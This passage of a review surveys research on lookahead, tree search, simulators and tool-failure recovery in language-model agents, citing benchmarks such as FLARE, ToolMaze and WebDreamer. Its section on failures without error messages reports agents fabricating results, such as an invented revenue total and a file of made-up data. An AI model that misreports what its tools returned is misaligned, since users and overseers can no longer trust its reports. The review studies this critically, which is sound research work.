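Besides looking ahead, a tree-search agent calls the model more often than a ReAct agent, sees more of the environment and can return to earlier states. A higher score therefore doesn't show how much the agent gained from lookahead. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of lookahead by giving agents perfect predictions of where each action leads and varying only how the agents chose.

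### Choosing with perfect predictions

Most of the tests use a knowledge graph, a network in which each link states a fact about two things, such as a film and its director. To find the city where the director of *The Third Man* was born, an agent can follow one link from the film to the director and another to his birthplace. A link from the film to its shooting location, Vienna, might look just as promising because it leads straight to a city, but the director was not born there. Each agent received a part of the graph that contained a route to the answer, so it could not fail for lack of information.

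Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing:

- Step by step, the agent takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial routes whose immediate scores add up to the most.
- Short lookahead adds the score of each link to the score of the best-looking link after it, then takes the first link of the best pair.
- FLARE, their own method, simulates 16 routes of up to three links. A language model scores whole routes, and the program averages the scores of all routes that begin with the same link. The agent follows the link with the best average, then plans again from its new position.

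FLARE resembles LATS but commits to only one action at a time, so a bad estimate can spoil one step without determining the steps after it.

In Wang and colleagues' account, ordinary reasoning agents such as ReAct choose step by step. If $\hat{u}(s,a)$ is a score for how good action $a$ looks in state $s$, the agent follows

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{u}(s,a).$$

They prove that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly. Whichever action scores best, there is an environment in which that action earns nothing and another earns an arbitrarily large reward. In the train journey, for example, the agent has 60 euros, which covers the route through junction B (30 + 20) but not the one through junction A (10 + 70). If it scores tickets by price, it goes to A, however large the reward at the destination.

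Widening the search doesn't remove the problem, because a beam of any width will still fail in some environment. A beam of eight would keep the tickets to both A and B, but if the railway had eight dead ends with tickets as cheap as A's, those tickets would fill the beam and leave no place for the ticket to B.

The third proposition is that looking one action past the candidate is enough in environments like these. An agent that can foresee both the first purchase and the onward fare rejects A, however many cheap dead ends there are.

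However, the same trap can lie further away. If the unaffordable fare came on the third train, an agent that looked only two purchases ahead would still walk into it. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues consider an agent that counts the rewards of the next $k$ actions in a task of $H$ steps. In the worst case, it falls short of the best possible total by at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

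where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. With 21 steps and a lookahead of three, the agent can miss five such rewards. How far an agent needs to look thus depends on how late the consequences appear.

The table shows results for the four methods, averaged over three sets of questions. A "trap" is a first action that ranks among the best by immediate score but leads to a much worse outcome than another available action would.

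| Way of choosing | Began with a trap, % | Average step of the first error | Succeeded despite an error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Short lookahead | 23.6 | 2.8 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 17.8 | 3.2 | 29.7 |

The high trap rate for step-by-step choice is partly due to the definition, since only actions with high immediate scores could count as traps. The last column is more informative. Agents with lookahead made their first error later and were at least four times as likely as step-by-step agents to reach the answer after it. Wang and colleagues report that lookahead helped wherever on the route the error occurred. This makes sense because an agent that has taken a wrong turn also has to choose a way back, and predictions help with that choice too. FLARE still failed in about 70% of the cases where it made an error, often by going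 in circles or stopping too early.

On the hardest questions, average accuracy rose from 59.8% with step-by-step choice to 66.5% with short lookahead and 71.8% with FLARE. Beam search reached 63.3% despite falling into more traps, probably because some traps only made the route longer. In five of six comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using FLARE did better than GPT-4o choosing step by step.

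### The same designs in a household

Wang and colleagues also ran the designs on 200 ALFWorld tasks, using GPT-4o-mini and equal budgets.

| Design | Tasks solved, % |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.3 |
| Reflexion | 64.2 |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7 |
| ReAct with Monte Carlo tree search | 73.5 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning, with thinking | 77.4 |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8 |

Tree search solved about 24 more tasks than plain ReAct, which is too many to attribute to chance. FLARE's further gain of about nine tasks might be due to chance.

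Reflexion's 64.2% is well below its original result of 130 out of 134 games, but it originally had up to 12 attempts at each game. Under equal budgets, a restart uses up effort that another agent can put into a single attempt, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many restarts they allowed. The models also differ, since the original agent ran on GPT-3. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence about how much written notes help when restarts don't count against the budget. It is a better guide to situations in which they do.

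The trained policy is a bigger problem for Wang and colleagues. It scored within half a percentage point of FLARE without running any external search. They accept that it has partial lookahead, but object that its planning happens during training, so the agent cannot revise an early decision by comparing possible futures as it acts. This limitation may matter in unfamiliar environments, but it made no visible difference here.

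The proofs don't rule out such a result. They assume nothing about the score $\hat{u}$, which may be unrelated to the future. If each action's score equalled the best total reward still obtainable after it, an agent that always took the highest-scoring action would act perfectly without any search. A ReAct agent that estimates the onward fares in a thought before it buys a ticket already accounts for some of the future in its score. So the proofs show that short-sighted scores are dangerous, but experiments are needed to measure how short-sighted language models are.

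### Lookahead inside the model

Training can build lookahead into a neural network. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises two examples from games. Jenner and colleagues trained simple probes to read the internal state of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, and found in it the best moves up to three plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). Bush and colleagues found that the internal state of a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, encoded the sequence of pushes that would solve the puzzle.

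Language models seem to look less far ahead when they can't write anything down. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a graph with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. Given a target node at the end of one branch, the model has to name the first node on the way to it. All the first nodes look alike, so the model must trace the branch internally before choosing.

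A tiny network trained from scratch solved problems that required tracing a branch for three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off. The standard was lenient, since a model counted as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than chance. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also trained models to trace the branch backwards in written reasoning. After only 20 training updates, these models solved 20-step problems, the longest tested.

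Carrying out silent lookahead may also be easier than learning it. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis found that models trained only on problems of six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance, but some models trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps. Earlier researchers had trained small networks on easy and hard problems together, and those networks could solve problems of at least 15 steps. The limit therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, and better training could raise it.

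Two studies of models' internal states found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tests whether a probe can predict the next parts of a model's written reasoning from its internal state. For the next two steps, the right continuation was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time. The probe could predict further ahead only in tasks with a regular pattern. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) also found that models keep some unused information about correct continuations.

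The train journey requires looking only two purchases ahead, which is well within all but the strictest of these limits. An agent with an estimate of both onward fares should be able to work out the route, especially if it can write down its reasoning. But the agent may not act on the future it writes out.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models look ahead in a tournament of four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four wins. GPT-5 read the written reasoning of 14 models and extracted every move and reply they considered. The deepest line they considered averaged 1.8 plies (moves by either player), and the highest average for any model was about 3.5. An earlier study estimated that people look four to six plies ahead, but it inferred this from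 their moves rather than from a record of their reasoning.

Next, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each move from the tree the model had written. One formula used the whole tree and assumed that both sides would play well. A "myopic" formula used only the board right after the candidate move. The myopic formula predicted the moves better for every model they analysed. On turns where only one formula was right, it was the myopic one 1,236 times and the full-tree one 512 times. Deleting paragraphs from the models' reasoning also showed that the chosen move depended mostly on the shallow parts.

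Among the 14 models Chen and colleagues studied, those that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking deeper gave no measurable benefit. The study had to leave out models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 because their developers show only summaries of the reasoning. Stronger models may make better use of the futures they write down, but much of what these 14 models wrote had no effect on the move, so it was not lookahead by the definition used here.

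### How reliable the scorer must be

In an external search, the program compares the predicted outcomes and picks the action, so the predictions affect what the agent does. The search requires a prediction of the state each action leads to and a judgement of how good that state is. In Wang and colleagues' tests with knowledge graphs, the states were exact, but FLARE used a language model to judge the routes, and those judgements could be wrong.

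*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) examines how accurate an agent's predictions must be. It separates an agent into a generator that proposes solutions, a scorer that judges them and a method that connects the two. In the simplest method, re-ranking, the generator writes several complete solutions and the agent keeps the one with the best score. Tree search and repeated correction were clearly better than re-ranking only if the scorer was right at least 90% of the time. With language models as scorers, the gain in accuracy was often too small to justify the extra computation.

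Search needs an accurate scorer because errors compound over successive choices. As a simplified example, suppose a solution requires five choices, each between a good branch and a bad one, and the search never goes back. A scorer that is right 90% of the time gets all five right in 59% of cases, and one that is right 80% of the time does so in 33%. With re-ranking, the scorer judges only finished solutions, so it has fewer chances to discard a good one partway through. A real tree search can return to a branch it passed over, so it can recover from some mistakes, but it also requires many more judgements from the scorer.

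The 90% figure comes from one study's models and tasks in early 2024, so it is not a general threshold. The needed accuracy should be lower when mistakes are easy to undo, and higher when the search is deep or permanently discards branches. Other results also suggest that search helps less when evaluations are less accurate. For instance, Koh and colleagues' web agents lost most of their gain from search when GPT-4o judged each page once instead of 20 times.

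A bad scorer can even make a search worse than no search. *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) tested an agent that plans four subgoals before it starts, then notes its progress on the current subgoal before each action. In one version, the model writes a single plan. In the other, a beam search builds the plan one subgoal at a time, and the model rates each partial plan between 0 and 1. The program multiplies these ratings and keeps the two highest-scoring partial plans at each stage. This can take 42 model calls, compared with one for the single plan.

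The table gives success rates in percent, with the single plan first. ScienceWorld consists of simulated school experiments, and Jericho is a set of 20 text adventures.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3 / 84.3 | 64.0 / 63.5 | 40 / 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4 / 70.1 | 45.0 / 43.6 | 20 / 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7 / 46.3 | 33.6 / 26.5 | 10 / 5 |

The single plan did better in all nine comparisons. Some of the gaps are tiny (a five-point gap on Jericho is a difference of one game), and Jung and Jung used a single random seed. But there is no sign that the extra 41 calls helped.

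Jung and Jung attribute this to the scorer, which never checked a plan against the environment. Until the last subgoal, it rated whether the steps so far fitted together, not whether they would lead to the goal. For example, a plan for melting something might include the plausible subgoal "change its state to liquid", which only repeats the goal and leaves out the heat source. If every candidate leaves out the heat source, searching among them won't supply it.

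When Jung and Jung told the planner to name the necessary operations, GPT-4o's success rose by up to 16.7 points on tasks involving processes such as melting and boiling. The weakest model benefited from this instruction only with beam search, and its single plans got slightly worse. Search can therefore help once good candidates are available. The beam search compared descriptions of plans without predicting the states they would lead to, so the results are stronger evidence against careless scoring than against lookahead.

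### Predicting what an action will do

Predicted states can be inaccurate and still be useful, as long as the errors don't change the agent's choice. In the train journey, the agent needs to predict that it can afford the route through B but not the one through A. After paying 10 euros for the ticket to A, it would have 50 left, so any forecast above 50 euros for the next fare rules A out. The true fare is 70 euros, so the forecast can be almost 20 euros too low. At B, the agent would have 30 euros left and the true next fare is 20, so the forecast can be up to 10 euros too high. But if the agent guessed 35 euros for the fare from A, that route would look affordable and, at 45 euros in total, cheaper than the one through B.

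Errors also build up when each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model predicts each state correctly 90% of the time, all ten predictions in a chain will be correct only about 35% of the time. RAP, which searches through states that a language model predicts, did much worse on twelve-move puzzles than on six-move ones, as one would expect.

Short predictions suit web browsing because trying an action on a live website may have real effects, such as placing an order. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) presents WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts what a web page would look like after each candidate action, so the agent can compare actions without performing them. WebDreamer did substantially better than agents without lookahead on three benchmarks. It was competitive with tree search that tries actions on the site itself, and was four to five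 times as efficient.

Language models have evidently seen enough websites to make useful predictions about them, and training improves these predictions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.1 million artificial examples of web interaction performed about as well as GPT-4o in this role, and did better after further training on a particular type of website. But a model can't guess some facts from experience with similar pages. It can predict that a button marked "Buy" will complete a purchase, but probably not that the onward fare from A is 70 euros.

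### When agents have a simulator but use it badly

In WebDreamer and FLARE, the program runs the predictions, so the agent must look ahead. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, instead offered a simulator as an optional tool to nine models that accept images. At each step, the model could perform an action for real or try it in the simulator first.

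Four of the tasks were interactive: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. For these, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment.

Few models benefited. The table gives average success on the four tasks and the share of tasks in which the model used the simulator at least once.

| Model | Success without simulator, % | Success with simulator, % | Tasks in which it used the simulator, % |
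|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | almost 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22 |

Six of the nine models did worse with an exact simulator than without one. GPT-5 gained only a little on average, but with the simulator it improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. A wrong move in these tasks can be fatal or hard to undo, so trying moves in a simulator first should be especially useful there.

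Some models hardly ever used the simulator on a particular task. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used it in only 0.3% of the navigation tasks. Rates below 1% were much more common in a separate test with questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator that sometimes produced misleading pictures. GPT-5 never used it there. Avoiding it may have been reasonable given the quality of the pictures, and accuracy was nearly the same with and without it.

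Using the simulator more often did not help. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every interactive task, and its score fell by eight points. Qian and colleagues found that models often got stuck in loops, planned repeatedly without acting, or misread what the simulator showed. Attempts with many simulator calls succeeded less often, though this may be because harder tasks led to more calls. When the instructions required a simulation before every real action, average success fell further.

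Some of the loss may come from how the set-up counts steps. As Qian and colleagues describe the procedure, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real one does, so an agent that tries every action in the simulator first can take only half as many real actions. That would be worthwhile where a single mistake is fatal, but not where the agent could try the action and correct it.

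The results still show that lookahead requires more than access to accurate predictions. A model also has to decide when a prediction is worth making, simulate the alternatives as well as its first idea, and change its choice if the predicted result is bad. Qian and colleagues found that models often used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made. FLARE avoids this because the program runs the comparison, and training could perhaps teach a model to make the comparison unprompted. The experiment did not include Claude or Gemini, and its newest models date from 2025.

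### When the right next step isn't enough

In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) wrote simple games in which a program can calculate the best next action at any moment. The program described this action to a ReAct agent as a small task that required no further planning. The agent therefore got the benefit of perfect lookahead without having to search or decide when to look ahead.

They compared this help with an exact summary of the current state, and with the same summary after deleting the earlier history from the context so that old information could not distract the model. Most tests used Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with their built-in thinking mode switched off.

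Advice on the next step helped models of all sizes on average, but the most useful kind of help depended on the game. Planning advice helped when agents had to cross a grid with holes. The summary of the state helped most in a game of searching a tree for a hidden number, since the agent had to remember which branches it had not explored. Deleting the history gave the largest gain in a game of removing items from a list. Overall, deleting the history helped the two smaller models and harmed the two larger ones, which could apparently use the old information.

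In the list game, an agent can identify the right items to remove and still fail. Suppose it has to remove B and D from the list A, B, C, D, E by giving their positions, counting from zero. Removing B, at position 1, moves D from position 3 to position 2. If the agent doesn't account for this shift and removes position 3, it deletes E. It can't restore E, and it can't go back for D because the rules allow removals only from left to right.

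In such games, a small error rate is enough to ruin a long task. Rakhsha and colleagues found cases in which more than 60% of an agent's actions were the best available, yet it almost never completed the task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a task of 20 irreversible steps without an error in about 36% of its attempts. At 99% per step, that rises to about 82%. In the tree game, by contrast, a wrong branch uses up only some of the agent's limited moves, and an agent that remembers where it has been can go back and try another.

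## Switching to other means when a tool fails

Agents have to recover from tool failures as well as their own bad choices. Dong and colleagues logged 177,700 tool results from agents working through nine public benchmarks, and about one in seven was an error.

### Four responses to a failure

An agent whose tool has failed can respond in four useful ways:

- Repeat the call. This works if the fault is temporary, such as an overloaded server.
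- Substitute another tool that does the same job. In the train journey, one of two booking tools is down, and the agent only has to call the other.
- Rebuild the plan. If the only tool that quotes share prices in euros is down, the agent may still be able to get the price in dollars, look up the exchange rate and multiply.
- Stop and report. An agent at junction A with 50 euros cannot pay the onward fare of 70, and the traveller needs to know.

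Either retrying a failed tool or abandoning it can be a mistake. The ReAct agents that kept repeating a useless command should have tried something else, while an agent that gives up after one timeout may have needed only a second call. The error message often doesn't show whether the fault is temporary or whether there is another way to do the task.

Many benchmarks score a sensible stop the same as a failure. *Bench2Robust* (2026) adds faults to existing benchmarks and includes cases where the goal can no longer be reached. It uses those cases only for training, because the original scoring gives no credit for recognising that a task has become impossible.

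### How ToolMaze works

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark that covers all four responses. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools for areas such as travel, shopping and office work. They built each task as a graph before writing the request. The nodes are tool calls, and the links show which calls need the output of others. A program then listed every valid route through the graph, so the right ways to recover are known in advance.

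The tasks come in four levels:

- Level 1 is a single chain of calls with no alternative.
- Level 2 has a step that the agent can usually replace directly with another tool.
- Level 3 has a group of calls that the agent can replace only with a different group of calls.
- Level 4 combines several such choices in one task, which on average takes 11 calls and has six valid routes.

Each task runs once without failures and once with each of four kinds of failure. In an announced failure, the tool returns an error code. In a silent one, it returns correctly formatted but wrong data, such as a negative price or the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. A temporary failure affects only the first call to the tool, and a permanent one affects every call. If several tools are interchangeable, the one the agent calls first fails and the others keep working, so an agent cannot avoid the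 failure by happening to pick a working tool first.

In one level 3 task, the agent can produce a weather alert through more than one combination of tools, but the tool that fetches the alert fails. If the failure is announced, the agent should call the tool again when the failure is temporary and switch to another combination when it is permanent. One model facing an announced, permanent failure remained stuck on the broken tool. If the failure is silent, the tool returns corrupted weather data, and the agent first has to notice that the data make no sense. One model passed the corrupted data to the next tool without checking, while another saw the inconsistency, repeated the call and got clean data. When the data stayed corrupted, a successful model switched to another combination of tools.

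Stopping is the right response only when the agent has no other way to complete the task. In a level 1 task, the tool that converts a date and time kept returning corrupt data. One model recognised the problem but still went on to the next tool, which counts as a failure.

ToolMaze reports three measures. The success rate is the share of all attempts that end correctly, including those that end with a correct decision to stop. The recovery rate counts only attempts in which the agent ran into the fault, and gives the share in which it then took a valid way out. The recovery cost measures wasted calls. If the shortest way to finish after the fault takes $c^*$ calls and a successful agent takes $c$, the cost is

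$$1 - \frac{c^*}{c}.$$

An agent that needs eight calls where six would do has a cost of 0.25. An agent that fails has a cost of 1.

The cost metric is flawed because an attempt that never reaches the fault adds zero to the average. For silent permanent failures, Qwen3.5-397B had a lower cost than GLM-5.1 (0.69 versus 0.89), even though it succeeded less often (2.3% versus 8.5% of the time). Its lower cost probably reflects tasks that it abandoned or got wrong before any tool failed. The success and recovery rates are safer to compare.

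### What a warning changes

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two prompts. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request and does not mention failures. The other warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and mentions that other combinations of tools may work. It also tells the agent to check whether results are sensible and to report if nothing works. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four levels.

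| Kind of failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | – | 71.3 | – |
| Announced, temporary | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Announced, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |
| Average of the four failures | 21.9 | 42.0 | 26.4 | 46.3 |

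Under the standard prompt, Claude ranked first of the nine models without failures, but only fifth on average with them. The warning nearly doubled Claude's average under failures, and when the failures were temporary and announced, it brought Claude's score almost back to its level without failures. These gains are much larger than the variation between runs, since a second set of runs without failures differed from the first by at most 3.5 points for any model.

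The levels show which of the four responses are hard for agents. Substituting corresponds to level 2, rebuilding to level 3, and the other two responses to level 1. The next table covers only announced failures and lists the success rate under the standard prompt first, then under the warning.

| Response the task requires | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 36 / 80 | 74 / 82 | 47 / 65 |
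| Substitute a tool | 55 / 70 | 68 / 75 | 67 / 69 |
| Rebuild the plan | 23 / 35 | 38 / 41 | 28 / 33 |
| Stop and report | 6 / 21 | 5 / 39 | 3 / 16 |

Without failures, Claude completed between 79% and 87% of the tasks at each of these levels, so the tasks themselves don't explain the gaps. All three models were much better at finding a replacement for one tool than at finding a new sequence of calls. This suggests that an alternative has to be fairly obvious for an agent to switch to it.

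The low scores for stopping are partly due to the benchmark. The standard prompt pushes the agent to finish everything, and the agent fails if it calls any other tool after a permanent failure at level 1. A helpful assistant might reasonably finish the parts of a request that still work and then report what is missing.

The warning improved one of GPT-5.5's responses to failure and harmed another. GPT-5.5's average under failures rose from 31.2% with the standard prompt, which was better than Gemini's, to 43.6% with the warning, which was slightly worse than Gemini's. When an announced permanent failure left no alternative, the warning raised GPT-5.5's recovery rate from about 19% to 86%. But at level 3, where it needed to rebuild the plan, its recovery rate fell from 11% to 5%. GPT-5.5 seems to have become too ready to stop. On the longest tasks with such a failure, it succeeded 8% of the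 time after the warning, compared with 35% for Gemini.

The warning helped GPT-5.5 far more with silent failures. At level 3, its success rate on temporary silent failures rose from 7% to 59%. The model could evidently recognise bad data and repeat the call, but it rarely did so without the warning. This unused ability matters when judging how goal-directed an agent is.

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues overstate their results by describing replanning as a bottleneck that neither larger models nor prompting addresses. In the body of the paper, they more accurately call a warning in the prompt a partial remedy. A few sentences of instructions doubled Claude's score and raised Gemini's by 20 points, although both remained well below their undisturbed scores. Some of the gain may come from telling the agent what the benchmark counts as success. Testing a prompt with the stopping rule but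 no mention of corrupt data would help separate the two effects.

### Does recovery improve with scale?

Zhu and colleagues also report that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion. They fitted a straight line to the results of six open-weight models, with size on a logarithmic scale. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the undisturbed success rate rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88.

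Six models are few for such a precise ratio, and they come from developers who trained them differently. Two of the models, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion and with 397 billion parameters, are from the same generation. In the first set of undisturbed runs, the smaller completed 41.5% of the tasks and the larger 42%. In the second set, the gap was 6.5 points. In both sets, an elevenfold increase in size improved completion much less than the fitted line predicts, so the line probably reflects differences between developers as well as size.

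The two measures also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. The recovery rate averages announced temporary failures, which most models already handle well, with silent ones, which nearly all handle badly. It also excludes attempts that ended before the fault. A weak model may reach the fault mainly in easier tasks, which would inflate its recovery rate and make the line look less steep. Relative to the average score on each measure, the ratio is closer to two than to 3.66.

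Recovery may still lag behind other abilities. Claude had the highest undisturbed score, but its recovery was ordinary or poor until the prompt mentioned failures. However, developers can train for recovery directly, as Agent-Reflex did. A trend across six models that doesn't control for training is also weak evidence about how fast recovery could improve.

### Failures without an error message

Other tests confirm that agents respond much more reliably to error messages than to bad data. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some apparent detections of wrong values may have been false alarms.

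Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four ReAct-style agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, made a chosen tool fail, and examined what the agents finally told the user. In 2,100 runs with faults, the agents reached the correct result 45.6% of the time. They reported a failure or gave no result in 37.1% of runs, and stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact in the remaining 17.3%.

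When a tool returned partial data, agents gave invented or wrong answers in 38.3% of runs. In one case, the tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents mostly reported the failure honestly, and they gave invented or wrong answers in 15.3% of runs.

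With lasting faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once gave a false answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7% for those that repeated it three or more times. This is the opposite of what one would expect if agents made things up because many failed attempts had left them short of steps. The persistent agents rarely solved the task, but they usually said so. Repetition may not cause this honesty, since it is also a sign that the agent has noticed the fault.

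Removing the written reasoning raised the share of false answers by 8.3 percentage points. This suggests that ReAct's thoughts, whose value is disputed, can help an agent question a result even if they do little for its choice of commands. Adding a second, stronger model to monitor the agent and code to check its answer against the tool results cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones to 56.3%.

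In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a program checks tool results and, when one violates an expected property, attaches a note that names the violation and the tools available for recovery. On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent failures, these notes raised success across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. The agent no longer had to detect the fault or search for alternatives, so the gain shows how much those two steps had limited its success.

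### The same error in a different place

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to see whether it matters where an error appears in the context. Some errors were temporary, so the model had to repeat the same call. Others stated a value that the model had to correct. The rest could not be fixed, so the model had to stop and tell the user.

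The scaffold normally leaves the error in the tool's result. Woo and colleagues compared this with four other ways of presenting the error. One adds a sentence of advice to the result, for example saying that a retry should succeed. The other three put the error and the same advice in a note in the user's part of the conversation, and either keep or delete the record of the failed call.

With the failed call and its error left in place, as is usual, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time, and Qwen3-8B never did. When the scaffold deleted the failed call and moved the error into a note, Qwen3-8B repeated the call every time, even without advice. But it also became more likely to call again when it should have stopped. Adding advice fixed this for Qwen3-8B, but not for every model.

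In the usual form, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after 95% of unfixable errors. It stopped after only 2% when the failed call was deleted and the note was added to the user's last message, but after 100% when the failed call was kept and the same note followed in a new message. A small change in the scaffold can therefore affect whether the same model keeps trying or stops, although no single form was best for every model.

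The new-message form, with automatic error detection, also raised success on ToolMaze's announced failures by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two larger ones. These tests used only level 1 tasks, which have no alternative route. A pass under a permanent failure means the agent stopped, so the gains measure repeating and stopping, not switching tools. The advice also included the right response, so the model did not have to work it out. When another program supplied advice based on the exact type of fault, success was a further 17 to 19 points higher.

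In a small test, a data service denied access to a coding agent. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new message. Without the message, it wrote a file of invented results in 5 of 12 runs.

Repeating a call can be dangerous if the call has side effects. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout does not prove that the operation failed. A booking tool may sell the 30-euro ticket to junction B and then lose the connection before confirming it. An agent that repeats the purchase has two tickets to B and no money for the onward train, so it should check its bookings first. Switching to another route is also risky. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an alternative route can reach the goal but drop a safeguard that the original route contained.

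### ReAct and Reflexion with faulty tools

The few direct comparisons don't show that Reflexion handles faulty tools better than plain ReAct, even though it makes the agent consider what went wrong. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) injected faults such as timeouts and rate limits into simulated tasks like booking flights and handling support tickets. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Reflexion also made more extra calls per fault, 1.8 compared with 1.2. With so few faults, the difference in recovery could be chance, and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old.

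Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, compared the designs on 25 household failures, including power cuts, offline devices and sensors that disagreed. In their Reflexion agent, a second model call checked the record after every action. If it found confusion or repeated errors, the agent wrote a note and continued the task instead of restarting it, as the original Reflexion does. This version suits a home better because nobody can undo a power cut to begin the task again.

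Reflexion scored higher than ReAct with two of the six models tested and lower with four, and the margins of error overlapped in every case. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that both agent designs show promise for responding to failures, but the simple averages over the six models hardly differ: 43.5% for ReAct, 42.3% for Reflexion and 43.4% for a single answer without any loop. On 250 ordinary tasks with several devices, both agent designs did slightly worse than the single answer for most models.

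The scoring may miss some of a loop's benefits. It compares the agent's commands with an expected list, so an agent that restores the heating in a different way can lose points for the commands it did not need.

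## Whether the gains come from the design, more attempts or the model

Reflexion and tree search beat ReAct in many tests, but they also made more model calls and often received feedback from the benchmark on whether an attempt had succeeded. A program that repeats the task until it succeeds has both advantages without any notes or search tree. Newer models also complicate the comparison, because they may do in a plain loop what older ones needed a special design to do.

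### What repetition achieves by itself

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If an agent succeeds on 40% of attempts, three independent attempts raise its chance of at least one success to $1-0.6^3 = 0.784$, even if it learns nothing from its failures.

Gaining from more attempts requires a reliable check that picks out the successful one. An agent that picks one of its three answers at random is still right only 40% of the time. In the train journey example, three attempts could also cost the traveller 180 euros.

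The formula also treats every task as equally hard, which is rarely true. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs each of its test tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that it will solve 88% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. The true figure would be 63%, and no number of attempts could raise it above 67%.

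### Reflexion and LATS against plain retries

Early estimates of the gains from agent designs were very large. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed these gains as equivalent increases in training computation. If a model trained with computation $C$ performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with $C'$ does without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is $C'/C$. They estimated a gain of more than 10 for LATS on HumanEval, using about 80 times as much computation as running the model normally. They compared LATS with ordinary prompting, so the estimate includes any gain that repeated attempts alone would have produced.

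Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, added the missing comparison. They ran published agents five times each on the 164 HumanEval problems, alongside three simple baselines:

- Retry asks GPT-4 for a program up to five times and stops when one passes the example tests that come with the problem.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, so that later programs differ more.
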